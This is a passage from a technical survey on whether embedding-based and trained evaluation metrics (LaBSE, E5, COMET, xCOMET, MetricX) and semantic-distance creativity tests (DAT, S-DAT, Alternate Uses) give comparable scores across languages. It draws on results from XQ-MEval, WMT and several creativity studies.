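Researchers can measure this by computing the correlation with human ratings separately for each combination of languages, then again for all the pairs pooled together. If some combinations get higher scores than others at the same quality, the pooled correlation is lower than the average of the separate ones. This method tests comparability, unlike the studies of summaries and sentence pairs above.

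In the 2020 paper, pooling ten language combinations reduced LaBSE's correlation from 0.744 to 0.731. *Modular Sentence Encoders* repeated the test on two sets of translated sentence pairs. Pooling lowered LaBSE's correlation by 0.010 on the first set and 0.023 on the second, and multilingual-E5's by 0.232 and 0.121. On the second set, multilingual-E5 had the higher average correlation within single languages (0.742 against 0.680), even though its scores were much less comparable across languages. The size of the difference between the models' losses is uncertain because the LaBSE results cover 23 languages and the E5 results only ten.

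A small loss doesn't mean that the offset is negligible. Suppose two language combinations contain the same sentence pairs, with the same ratings and an equal spread of scores. If the correlation within each is r and the offset is d standard deviations of the scores, then

pooled correlation = r / √(1 + d²/4)

With r = 0.75 and d = 0.4, the pooled correlation is 0.735, a loss of 0.015. But if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, that d is an offset of 0.06, which is enough to change who passes at a fixed cut-off. LaBSE's small losses therefore show that its scores are more comparable than multilingual-E5's, but not that a single cut-off would be fair.

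Grading across languages also requires a model to detect when an answer resembles the reference but means something else. Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, tested this with German and French news sentences. For each sentence, GPT-4 wrote four alternatives to the true translation with similar wording but a different meaning. In one German example, a party "refuses" its election programme instead of adopting it. The model had to score the true translation as most similar to the original sentence.

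| Embedding model | True translation ranked first |
|---|---|
| LaBSE | 94.4% |
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base | 91.6% |
| multilingual-E5-large | 91.2% |
| gte-multilingual-base | 90.5% |
| multilingual-E5-base | 87.1% |

Guessing would give 20%, so all five models are good at this, but even LaBSE preferred a false sentence about once in 18 cases. The test measures validity across one pair of well-resourced languages, but not same-language preference, which would affect all five candidates equally because they are in the same language.

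Michail and colleagues also looked at alternatives that differed from the true translation by a single word. They compared how much that word lowered the similarity to a sentence in the same language and to one in the other language. The two drops correlated at 0.93 for mpnet, 0.82 for LaBSE and 0.71 for multilingual-E5-large. With E5, how much a wrong word lowers the similarity score therefore depends considerably on whether the reference is in the student's language.

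## Translation metrics trained on human ratings

The scale of cosine scores depends on the embedding model. A trained metric adds a network that predicts human ratings, and this network could in principle learn to correct for differences between languages, for example by lowering Hindi scores if Hindi cosines run high. But the ratings it learns from are uneven, so it can also introduce differences that the embedding model did not have. Machine translation is the best field for studying this because researchers have collected human ratings for dozens of language pairs.

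### From three embeddings to one rating

COMET is the best-known family of such metrics. As Rei and colleagues describe it, a multilingual encoder first gives every token of the source, the translation and the reference a vector at each of its layers. COMET mixes the layers using learned weights, then averages the token vectors to get one embedding per text. It joins the results into one long vector:

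x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

Here h is the embedding of the translation, r that of the reference and s that of the source. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. If h is (4, 3) and r is (3, 4), then h ⊙ r is (12, 12), whose entries add up to 24, the numerator of the cosine in the earlier example. The absolute difference |h − r| is (1, 1). A small network turns the long vector into a score, and training adjusts both this network and the encoder to reduce the squared difference between that score and the human rating.

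The small network receives the source embedding only through products and differences. Rei and colleagues found that adding the source embedding on its own hardly helped, and they note that the embeddings of different languages are poorly aligned. The network also receives the full embeddings of the translation and the reference. Since such embeddings usually encode which language a text is in, the network can in effect learn a separate scoring rule for each language.

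Later metrics are variations on this design. COMETKiwi needs no reference translation, xCOMET also marks the errors it detects, and Google's MetricX predicts an error score, so lower values mean better translations.

### What the ratings measure

Most of the available training data are direct assessments, in which raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100. MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) instead deducts points for each error, commonly 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, up to 25 points per sentence.

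Even with fixed deductions, German and Japanese annotators could draw the line between minor and major errors differently. The formula also varies. Rei and colleagues used an in-house version that divides the penalty by sentence length. If length means the number of words, the same error lowers the score more in Turkish than in English, because Turkish uses fewer words to say the same thing.

A newer method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), combines the two approaches. Annotators mark errors and then set the final score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 of that year's 16 language pairs used ESA. The slider has fixed labels (33 is "flawed" and 66 is "good"), but raters in different languages may interpret them differently.

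### How uneven ratings enter a metric

Ratings cover far fewer languages than the encoders do. For the first COMET models, Rei and colleagues had 173,000 post-edited translations in only four directions, such as English to Latvian, 12,000 MQM-rated translations from English into 12 languages or regional varieties, and a collection of ranked translations in 24 language pairs. For every other language, the metric depends on how well its training on the rated languages transfers.

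Where ratings exist, their averages differ widely. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) computed the average direct assessment, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 37 translation directions in the WMT data. The lowest average is 0.510, for German to Czech, and the highest is 0.910, for Hindi to Bengali. Translations from English average 0.841 into German, 0.775 into Chinese, 0.745 into Japanese and 0.616 into Finnish. The target language's resource level can't explain all of this, since translations into Czech average 0.767 from English but 0.510 from German. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to the quality of the translation systems that took part, though stricter raters in some languages would have the same effect.

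A metric can absorb such averages because of how it learns. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average rating of all the translations that look the same to the network. If the embeddings show little about a translation's quality, that average lies close to the average for the language. A simplified formula captures this:

prediction = w × evidence + (1 − w) × average rating in that language

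The weight w on the evidence from the embeddings is higher when the embeddings contain more information about quality, and the language's average rating gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Suppose the evidence points to a rating of 0.70 and w is 0.8. If the average rating is 0.84 in German and 0.62 in Finnish, the metric predicts 0.728 for the German translation and 0.684 for the Finnish one, a difference of 0.044 at equal quality. Because w is also the slope of the predicted score, the same change in quality changes the Finnish score less if the encoder handles Finnish less well and w falls to 0.5 for that language. The imbalance in the ratings therefore adds to the effect of the imbalance in the encoder's training text.

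Zouhar and colleagues tested the effect of the ratings directly by retraining COMET-22, a widely used version from 2022, without a quarter of the ratings for one translation direction. They scored the same translations from English each time.

| Ratings removed before training | Average score in German | Average score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest quarter for German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
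| Highest quarter for German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Lowest quarter for Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest quarter for Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The metric's average score for the same Chinese translations changed by 0.038 depending on which Chinese ratings it was trained on. Removing the lowest Chinese ratings from the training data raised the German scores by 0.013, but removing the lowest German ratings left the Chinese scores unchanged. A metric's offsets would therefore be hard to work out from the average ratings alone.

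A metric can learn to use any other feature that goes with higher ratings. In another experiment, the researchers put the year of the competition in front of each translation during training. Ratings had averaged 0.721 in 2019 and 0.749 in 2021. The trained metric gave the same test translations an average of 0.737 when they were labelled 2019 and 0.749 when they were labelled 2021. A metric could learn to use a text's language in the same way, since the language is at least as easy to recognise as a year label.

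Trained metrics also have something like a similarity floor, in that unrelated text scores well above zero. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET-22 fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the source. These sentences averaged 0.373 in German, 0.434 in Chinese and 0.472 in Ukrainian, while a real system's translations scored 0.837, 0.862 and 0.832. The gap between languages also depends on the software version. The real system's Chinese score exceeded its German score by 0.115 with an outdated version of the COMET package, but by only 0.025 with a current version and the same model.

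### The same number of errors in nine languages

These experiments show that ratings can shift a metric's scale, but they don't measure how uneven the scales of existing metrics are. Measuring this requires translations of known and equal quality in several languages. *XQ-MEval*, published in July 2026 in the ACL conference's *Findings* series, provides such translations from English into Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Sinhala, Spanish and Vietnamese.

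The researchers started from 102 English sentences with high-quality translations in all nine languages. They had GPT-4o insert one major error at a time into these translations. There were four kinds of error: added information, omitted information, a wrong translation, or words left in English. Each kind was placed once in the first half of a sentence and once in the second, giving up to eight faulty versions per sentence.

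Native speakers then rejected versions in which the change did not alter the meaning, or in which GPT-4o had also changed something else. Two people checked each of six languages, and one person checked each of Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese. More than 90% of the possible versions passed in every language. The two reviewers agreed in 96% to 98% of cases, but two people who each accept about 96% of the versions would agree about 92% of the time by chance.

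Finally, the researchers combined errors that did not overlap, producing translations with one to five major errors. Under MQM, these lose 5 to 25 points in every language. For each language and number of errors, they drew 102 translations, scored them with nine metrics, and repeated this ten times.

The paper summarises the differences between languages with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores divided by their mean. It would be close to zero if all languages shared one scale. The last column of the table shows a different measure, calculated from the published scores and explained below.

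| Metric | Type | Variation, one error | Variation, five errors | Spread between languages, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | Shared word pieces | 1.5% | 10.0% | 0.34 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 7.6% | 16.2% | 1.30 |
| BLEURT-20 | Trained, with reference | 1.6% | 13.8% | 0.61 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 2.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
| xCOMET-XL | Trained, with reference | 10.0% | 28.7% | 0.93 |
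| MetricX-23 | Trained, with reference | 22.8% | 24.0% | 0.95 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 2.4% | 3.8% | 0.33 |
| COMETKiwi-23 | Trained, no reference | 6.1% | 18.9% | 0.67 |
| MetricX-23-QE | Trained, no reference | 23.6% | 15.4% | 0.88 |

Every metric scores translations with the same number of errors differently depending on the language. For most metrics, this variation grows as quality falls, so testing only good translations would understate it.

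chrF scores also vary considerably across languages, even though chrF uses no embeddings, so embeddings are not the only cause of the variation. chrF counts the sequences of up to six characters that a translation shares with the reference. For translations with three errors, the average score is 54 in Chinese, 57 in Japanese, and between 70 and 77 in the other seven languages. Six Chinese characters often span several words, so a single error probably breaks a larger share of the matching sequences.

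The percentages are a poor guide to which metric is fairest, because they depend on where each metric's scale has its zero. MetricX-23 predicts errors on a scale from 0 to 25, and at one error its average score is only 2.5. Dividing by such a small number makes the variation look large. Subtracting every score from 25, so that higher means better, keeps the differences between scores the same size but lowers the percentage at one error from 22.8% to 2.5%, the same as for COMET-22.

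The last column avoids this problem by expressing the spread in errors. It is the standard deviation between languages at three errors divided by the average loss per additional error. This gives 4.10/4.30 = 0.95 for COMET-22 and 10.8/11.6 = 0.93 for xCOMET, so the two are equally uneven by this measure, although xCOMET's percentages are about four times as high. With both, a typical difference between languages is about as large as the effect of one major error. COMETKiwi-22 is much more even, with a typical difference equal to a third of an error.

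### Which languages score higher

The average scores at three errors are not consistently high for German and low for Sinhala, so trained metrics do not simply favour languages with plenty of data. All scores except those for MetricX-23 are multiplied by 100.

| Language | COMET-22 | xCOMET | COMETKiwi-23 | MetricX-23 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.8 | 74.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
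| French | 74.5 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 5.5 |
| Chinese | 82.2 | 55.8 | 46.6 | 4.8 |
| Japanese | 85.2 | 49.8 | 49.4 | 3.9 |
| Sinhala | 85.9 | 37.1 | 55.8 | 6.1 |
| Lao | 79.1 | 36.1 | 46.6 | 7.2 |

Among German, Chinese and Japanese, German scores highest with xCOMET and lowest with COMETKiwi-23. Sinhala has the highest average of all nine languages with COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-23, but the second lowest with xCOMET.

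This reversal is stronger evidence than any single column. The metrics give conflicting results for the same texts, so at least one of them must grade the languages unequally, however serious the errors are. GPT-4o's Sinhala errors may have been milder than its German ones, and only one person checked them, but milder errors would raise the Sinhala scores with every metric and so can't explain the reversal.

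Which language's scores fall faster as errors increase also depends on the metric. From one to five errors, COMET-22 scores fall by 23.0 points for German and 12.9 for Sinhala, while xCOMET scores fall by 36.4 for German and 49.4 for Sinhala.

The average ratings do not predict the direction either. In the WMT data, translations from English into German had a higher average rating than those into Chinese, and those into Japanese had the lowest of the three. COMET-22 was trained on such direct assessments, yet it ranks the three languages in the opposite order. The comparison is rough because the averages include ratings up to 2023, while COMET-22's WMT data end in 2019. It still suggests that something else, perhaps the encoder, outweighs the effect Zouhar and colleagues produced by removing ratings.

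The availability of MQM data might explain part of the difference between languages in the xCOMET column. According to *XQ-MEval*, such data exist for Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish but not for the other four languages. At three errors, xCOMET scores average 58 for the five languages with MQM data and 46 for the four without. But Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have no MQM data, both score about 56, above French and Japanese.

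### Averages and cut-offs

The averaging problem in the earlier toy example also arises with real metrics. Suppose system A makes one major error per sentence in German and three in Japanese, and system B does the reverse, so both make the same total number of errors. The xCOMET scores here come from a run of *XQ-MEval* with five rounds of sampling, so they differ slightly from those above.

| System | German | Japanese | Average |
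|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.89 (one error) | 49.20 (three errors) | 70.5 |
| B | 72.83 (three errors) | 80.85 (one error) | 76.8 |

System B leads by 6.3 points because two more errors lower the Japanese score by 31.65 points but the German score by only 19.06, and averaging over the two languages halves the difference. A system therefore gains more by avoiding errors in Japanese than in German. Generally higher German scores don't explain the lead, since both averages include one German and one Japanese score. At one error, German scores 11.04 points more than Japanese. If this offset were constant, German with three errors would score 49.20 + 11.04 = 60.24, and both systems would average 70.5.

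COMET-22 gives the opposite result. System A averages 86.3 and system B 84.2, because errors lower the score more in German. The gap equals 0.021 on COMET-22's usual scale from 0 to 1. Lavie and colleagues estimate that when two systems differ by 0.017, there is an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference between them. Their estimate applies to comparisons within a language pair, but it shows that unequal slopes can create a gap large enough to be mistaken for a real improvement.

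The example is extreme in that the two systems have opposite strengths. A system that is better than another in every language will usually have the higher average, whatever the slopes. *XQ-MEval* also ranked ten artificial systems covering all nine languages, and rankings by average score correlated with the true order at 0.83 to 0.90 (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation). The researchers warn that the quality gaps between these systems were large, which made the task easy. For individual translations pooled over the languages, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.48, though part of that weakness is ordinary noise within each language.

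Zouhar and colleagues suggest also reporting the number of translation directions in which one system beats another. Each comparison stays within one direction, so offsets and slopes that differ between directions do not affect the count. However, a tiny win counts as much as a large one.

Both problems affect a single cut-off. At a cut-off of 55, the average German translation with three errors would pass and the average Japanese one would fail, even with the constant offset of 11.04. In the ten-round scores, German translations with five major errors average 55.0 with xCOMET, more than Sinhala translations with two (52.4). *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) avoids this by choosing a scoring model and a threshold separately for each translation direction.

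### Artificial and real errors

*XQ-MEval*'s translations match the reference word for word except for the inserted errors. Real translations also differ from the reference in harmless ways, and a metric may score correct paraphrases more reliably in German than in Lao. The dataset would not reveal such a difference. Its four kinds of error account for 46.3% of the errors in existing MQM data, and it includes no minor errors.

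Errors with equal deductions also may not be equally serious, because GPT-4o inserted them separately in each language. For example, one German sentence gained an extra detail where the Chinese version got a wrong verb. No one compared the seriousness of the errors across languages. An encoder may also treat an untranslated English word as less foreign in a German sentence than in a Japanese one.

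The researchers therefore looked for the same effect in real MQM ratings, which offered suitable data for only two directions, English to German and English to Russian. They sorted the translations into five groups, from no deduction to deductions of more than 15 points, and scored them with BLEURT, xCOMET and COMETKiwi-23. Translations in the same group got different scores in the two languages, most clearly with xCOMET. This supports the main finding, but the groups are broad. If the Russian translations in the group with deductions of up to 5 points mostly had one minor error and the German ones mostly had one major error, even a fair metric would score them differently.

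### Newer metrics at WMT 2025 and 2026

The metrics in *XQ-MEval*'s main tests date from 2023 or earlier. Newer metrics are not necessarily trained on more even data. Google first trained MetricX-25 on standardised direct assessments, which can reduce differences in rating averages. It then trained the metric on a mixture of MQM scores and raw direct assessments, which can bring those differences back. A label in the input indicates which kind of rating to predict.

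Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters at WMT 2025, but their tests could not detect an offset or unequal slopes between languages. For individual segments, they counted how often a metric ranked translations of the same source text in the same order as human raters did, then averaged over the language pairs. One entry replaced COMET-22's scores with ranks within each language pair, which changed the scale completely but left the segment-level result at 0.539.

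The results weakened the case that trained metrics are valid. The best three at the segment level were YiSi-1 (0.558), which compares embeddings without learning from ratings, chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553). MetricX-25, a trained metric, scored 0.530, or 0.539 in a version that uses the reference. The organisers have no firm explanation, but they note that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages were more varied.

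In the comparison of whole translation systems, COMET-22 also agreed less with human raters when the set included systems whose developers had probably tuned them to score well on such metrics. Its agreement was 0.709 with those systems included and 0.770 after the organisers left them out. The figure for chrF barely changed (0.789 and 0.786).

Lavie and colleagues also write that trained metrics are likely to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages. The shrinkage towards average ratings described above would have this effect if a metric had been trained mostly on poor translations in those languages. But the WMT data do not show whether the scores are lower when translations are of equal quality, and COMET-22's high scores for Sinhala in *XQ-MEval* are a clear exception.

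One of their analyses comes close to testing cut-offs. It covers translations that human raters scored below 10 out of 100, often because a system used the wrong language, dialect or script. For each metric, the organisers chose the cut-off that best identified these failures. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian (Cyrillic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
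| MetricX-25, with reference | 79% | 47% | 51% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| Baseline that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The 79% for Arabic is only slightly above the score of the baseline, which ignores the translation. Failures were so common in Arabic that flagging almost everything works well. An F1 score is therefore of little use for judging a metric unless one knows how common failures were in that language.

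Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22 often fails to detect when a translation is in the wrong language. When they replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, the average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, still higher than unrelated Russian sentences (0.463). They recommend running a language detector first and giving any translation in the wrong language a score of zero.

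The 2026 competition covered 21 language pairs, including Kazakh, Thai and Northern Sámi as target languages. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual translation models, the official results for predicted quality scores cover eight of these pairs. The segment-level results use Pairwise Difference Pearson, which compares differences between metric scores with differences between human scores. A constant offset cancels out of these differences, and unequal slopes would affect the result only if the calculation pooled the languages.

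WMT (2026) also introduced a task that depends on absolute quality. Participants labelled each translation as error-free or not, and the organisers compared these labels with human annotations. If a metric scored some languages higher than others for the same quality, a single cut-off would produce too many error-free labels in those languages and too few in the others. But participants could set a separate cut-off for each language, so a good result would not show that a metric's scores share one scale across languages.

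## Scoring creativity by the distance between words

Most embedding-based graders score answers higher the closer they are to a reference, but creativity tests score them higher for distance, on the theory that creative people connect ideas that are far apart in meaning. Creativity scores therefore depend heavily on the floor, the similarity a model gives to unrelated texts. In the LaBSE measurements for common-sense questions described earlier, floors varied about four times as much between language pairs as ceilings did.

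### The Divergent Association Task

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a person names ten words that are as different from each other as possible. "Cat" and "thimble" score higher than "cat" and "dog" because their vectors are further apart. Olson, Nahas and colleagues gave the task to 8,914 people in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021). Under the instructions printed in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, people may use only single English nouns, may not use names or technical terms, and should not simply list objects they can see around them.

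A program looks up each noun in GloVe, an older English model that gives every word one fixed vector. It normally uses the first seven valid nouns, so a few misspellings do no harm. Seven nouns make 21 pairs, and the score is

DAT = 100 × average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs

Scores can in theory range from 0 to 200, but *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* gives a typical range of 50 to 100.

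Even in English, the DAT is only a modest measure of creativity. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between the DAT and the Alternate Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. That task correlates with self-reported creative achievement at only about 0.17 to 0.22. They also wrote a simple program that picks words by their embedding distances. It scored 94.1, against a human average of 78.4, so a list can earn a high score without any creative thought.

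### How an offset becomes a difference in creativity

Suppose a German speaker and a Hindi speaker name the same seven things, each in their own language. If the average cosine between the words is 0.23 in German and 0.28 in Hindi, the German speaker scores 77 and the Hindi speaker 72. In one English-speaking sample, scores had a standard deviation of 6.13, so this five-point gap is about 0.8 standard deviations. If German scores follow a normal distribution with that spread and an average of 77, the Hindi speaker would rank at about the 21st percentile of German speakers despite giving an equally varied list.

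The embedding model lowers every Hindi speaker's score by the same five points, so a researcher comparing the two countries could report a highly significant difference in creativity that comes entirely from the model.

The offset does not matter when all participants answer in the same language. *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed may not change divergent thinking*, for example, uses a Japanese DAT with separate Japanese word vectors. This is reasonable for comparing Japanese participants with each other, but a Japanese score of 80 may not be equivalent to an English score of 80 from GloVe. Other researchers translate every noun into English before scoring, as in *Uncovering interactive effects of affective voice tone and personality diversity*. A later section examines this approach.

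### Alternate uses in twelve languages

The first large multilingual test of distance-based scoring used the Alternate Uses Task rather than the DAT. In *Multilingual Semantic Distance*, Patterson, Merseal and colleagues (2023) collected 107,672 responses from 6,522 people in 12 languages. The 22 laboratories that supplied the data had also obtained human ratings of the responses' creativity.

The automatic score is the distance between the object and the most distant word in the response. If someone suggests cutting a box into coasters, the score may be the distance between "box" and "coasters". The researchers computed these distances with two gap-filling models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. For each language, they chose the model and the layer or pair of layers whose distances agreed best with the human ratings.

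The table shows the chosen model and its average correlation with the ratings, computed across people rather than individual responses. Rater agreement is an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. For languages with several datasets, the table gives the range.

| Language | Best model | Correlation with ratings | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Multilingual BERT | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
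| Dutch | Multilingual BERT | 0.47 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| German | XLM-R | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| Spanish | XLM-R | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Russian | Multilingual BERT | 0.38 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Italian | Multilingual BERT | 0.37 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Polish | XLM-R | 0.35 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Arabic | XLM-R | 0.28 | One rater only |
| French | Multilingual BERT | 0.24 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| Chinese | Multilingual BERT | 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
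| Hebrew | XLM-R | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The correlation for Farsi, the twelfth language, was also below 0.30. Neither model was best overall, since each won in six languages.

Patterson and colleagues see no general bias towards English, because English leads Dutch by about as little as Dutch leads German. They attribute the spread mainly to differences between the datasets, which varied in sample size, number of raters, instructions, objects and time allowed (from eight seconds to ten minutes). Their explanation is plausible, especially as French does so poorly despite having plenty of text online.

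Noisy ratings explain only part of the spread. Chinese raters agreed least, and the Chinese correlation is among the lowest. But Italian raters agreed far more closely than English ones, and the Italian correlation is lower than the English one. Rater agreement, averaged over each language's datasets, has a correlation of only about 0.43 with the results across the ten languages with more than one rater.

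The lowest correlation, 0.23 for Hebrew, is also the least certain. It comes from 51 people, split into five groups of about ten, and in one group the correlation was −0.62. The 95% confidence interval for a sample of this size runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.48, so the true Hebrew value could be zero or nearly as high as the English one.

All the correlations may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layers and tested them using data from the same participants. This matters most in small samples, where chance has more influence on which layer looks best.

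Patterson and colleagues also checked the scores against personality and achievement questionnaires. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the automatic score predicted creative activities and achievements about as well as human ratings did, or better. Both were weak predictors, so this result only mildly supports the automatic score.

These results don't show whether a given distance represents the same level of creativity in two languages. English and German scores come from different networks. The researchers also standardised each rater's scores within each dataset, as Koto and colleagues did with their summary ratings, so the ratings cannot reveal an offset between languages.

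Using only the most distant word could even create an offset between languages, because longer responses have more chances to include a distant word and languages differ in how many words they need for the same idea. A single word that the model represents badly can also decide the score. Patterson and colleagues expect that a random string of words would score very high.

### S-DAT and the search for a steady model

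In *S-DAT*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tried to build a DAT that works in many languages without calibrating it separately for each. They planned to find an embedding model that already gives similar distances in all of them.

They translated 100 English nouns into the other languages and compared eight embedding models. For each model and language, they computed the distances between all pairs of nouns (100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950) and compared the distributions, which in effect tests the floor on parallel material. If a model has one scale for all languages, the same nouns should produce about the same mean and spread in each.

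Two of the eight models are not multilingual. If such a model's tokenizer handles a script badly, the distances between words in that script could become very small, and a Hindi speaker would then get a low score however varied their words were.

A model's support for many languages did not guarantee that its distances were comparable across them. Distances from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Microsoft's E5-Mistral varied considerably between languages. An older IBM Granite model with 278 million parameters was the most consistent. Its distance distributions were similar even for Hindi, Polish and Russian, which are not among the 12 languages it mainly targets, but the distribution for Japanese was slightly shifted.

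Haase and colleagues suspect that Granite is steady because IBM included synthetic text pairs in its training, but they did not test this. The number of languages is also unclear, since the abstract mentions eleven and the table of languages used in the study lists fifteen.

### Whether S-DAT can do without calibration for each language

S-DAT does have one calibration, which puts Granite's distances on the scale of the original test. The researchers fitted a straight line so that the 100 nouns would have the same mean and standard deviation as under GloVe:

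calibrated distance = a + b × raw distance

Because the constants a and b are the same for every language, this step multiplies an offset between languages by b rather than removing it. Suppose a model's raw distances have a standard deviation of 0.05 and GloVe's have 0.10. Then b is 2, and a raw offset of 0.02 between German and Hindi becomes 0.04, or four points on the test. A model with tightly packed vectors may therefore look more consistent across languages before calibration than after it.

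The percentiles published with S-DAT give a sense of how small an offset must be. They describe the same 8,572 people, scored by the original method and by S-DAT.

| Percentile | Original DAT | S-DAT |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 66.99 | 72.17 |
| 10th | 70.51 | 73.98 |
| 25th | 74.52 | 76.44 |
| 50th | 78.51 | 79.11 |
| 75th | 82.61 | 82.03 |
| 90th | 86.28 | 84.87 |
| 95th | 88.45 | 86.59 |

With S-DAT, a three-point offset would move the median person to just above the 75th percentile or just below the 25th. S-DAT scores are closer together than the original scores, so the same offset changes a person's rank more.

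Such an offset is easy to overlook in a plot of noun distances. Distances between single pairs vary widely, but a person's score averages many pairs and so varies much less. A shift that looks small compared with the spread of single distances can therefore be large compared with the differences between people's scores. Haase and colleagues judged the Granite distributions "rather stable and comparable" but did not specify how large a difference would be acceptable.

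Equal distributions also do not show that the distances are meaningful. If someone shuffled the Hindi vectors, so that "cat" received the vector for "bridge", for example, the 4,950 distances would have exactly the same distribution, but the scores would be worthless. A better check would be to correlate the Hindi and English distances, which would show whether the same pairs of nouns are close or distant in both languages.

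Even in English, matching the distributions did not make the two tests equivalent. S-DAT and the original DAT scored the same answers, but their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.67 in three samples. Many people would therefore rank quite differently on S-DAT than on the original DAT.

### Norms from Australian participants

Every person in the validation of S-DAT had taken the original English test in one of Olson and colleagues' studies. One sample was 141 students from Melbourne, and another was 285 students. The third, by far the largest, came from a national media campaign led by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. The paper covers the other languages only through the 100 translated nouns.

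The percentiles come from the same samples. A German speaker who scores 82 learns that about three quarters of these participants scored lower, but learns little about how other German speakers score. Haase and colleagues write that their norms represent a range of cultural backgrounds and linguistic contexts. The samples cover a wide range of ages, but answers to an English test cannot show how scores are distributed in Hindi or Japanese.

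In the two student samples, S-DAT scores correlated less strongly than the original's with other tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. The correlations with originality on the Alternate Uses Task were 0.17 and 0.24 for S-DAT, compared with 0.32 in both samples for the original. In a subset of 355 people from the large sample, the correlation was only 0.13 for both methods.

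Haase and colleagues see another drop in correlation as an advantage. S-DAT did not correlate significantly with a task in which people find a word that links two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". This task measures convergent thinking, which the DAT is not supposed to capture. In the larger student sample, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.08, proportionally more than the correlation with originality did, which supports their interpretation. In the smaller sample, both correlations fell by about half, which is what would happen if S-DAT were just a noisier measure.

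The researchers attribute the Japanese shift to their translations into kanji, which can be ambiguous on their own. They also expect word pairs to work less well in languages with complex word forms, such as Arabic. They say German compounds could distort the percentiles, since speakers can join ordinary nouns into rare ones.

Translated nouns can introduce bias, and Haase and colleagues recommend lists of words written in each language instead. Such lists would avoid translation errors but would no longer contain the same concepts. Because a difference between languages could then come from the choice of words, a sound test needs both kinds of list.

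S-DAT shows that choosing the right model can greatly reduce differences between languages, but according to the paper, languages with complex word forms or culturally specific associations may still need additional calibration. The paper also calls for future studies to examine whether some languages need their own norms.

### Later validations and the missing comparison

Newer creativity scorers learn from human ratings instead of relying on distance alone. In *CAP*, Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025) introduce CLAUS, which predicts ratings for the Alternate Uses Task in ten languages. They note that plain semantic distance typically correlates with human ratings of single responses at about 0.12 to 0.4, while trained scorers often exceed 0.7. The gain over the twelve-language study is probably larger than it looks, because that study correlated scores averaged for each person,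 which are less noisy than scores for single responses.

Like the translation metrics in the previous section, a trained scorer can learn the average rating of each language. Standardising the ratings within each language would prevent this, but it would also train the scorer to treat all language groups as equally creative on average.

In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) tested CLAUS and two scorers built on large language models on 49,391 German responses from 2,320 people. All three agreed substantially with human raters, though CLAUS agreed least. Its scores were also more narrowly and symmetrically distributed than the human ratings, which leaned towards the low end. A fixed cut-off for "creative" would therefore select a different number of responses with CLAUS than with human raters.

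The researchers also scored the same responses after translation into English. Scores from OCSAI, the scorer that agreed best with the raters, were distributed quite differently in the two languages, even though a check of 1,000 translations found only 2.4% to be inappropriate. OCSAI gave 37.8% of the German responses a score of exactly 2.3, while 94.2% of its scores for the English translations were exactly 1, 2 or 3. This result does not carry over directly to the DAT, because OCSAI generates its scores with a language model rather than computing them from distances.

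In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed research on language models and creativity up to June 2026 and found that studies comparing one scoring tool across languages are "largely absent". Agreement with human raters has tended to be lower outside a tool's training language, but they treat this as a gap in the evidence, not as proof of a systematic decline. The review is selective, so it may have missed some comparisons.

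Huang and colleagues ask researchers who use a tool outside its training language to provide evidence that it is calibrated for the new language. They add that human originality scores may not be comparable either. In one study of American and Chinese students, the number of ideas met the standard for comparing averages (scalar invariance), but originality met it only partly. An embedding model that graded both languages comparably would not solve this problem, because the two groups may differ in what they consider original.

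*Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) describes four samples that completed identical tasks, including Alternate Uses, in different languages. This avoids the differences in instructions and timing that complicated the twelve-language study, although the participants may still differ between samples.

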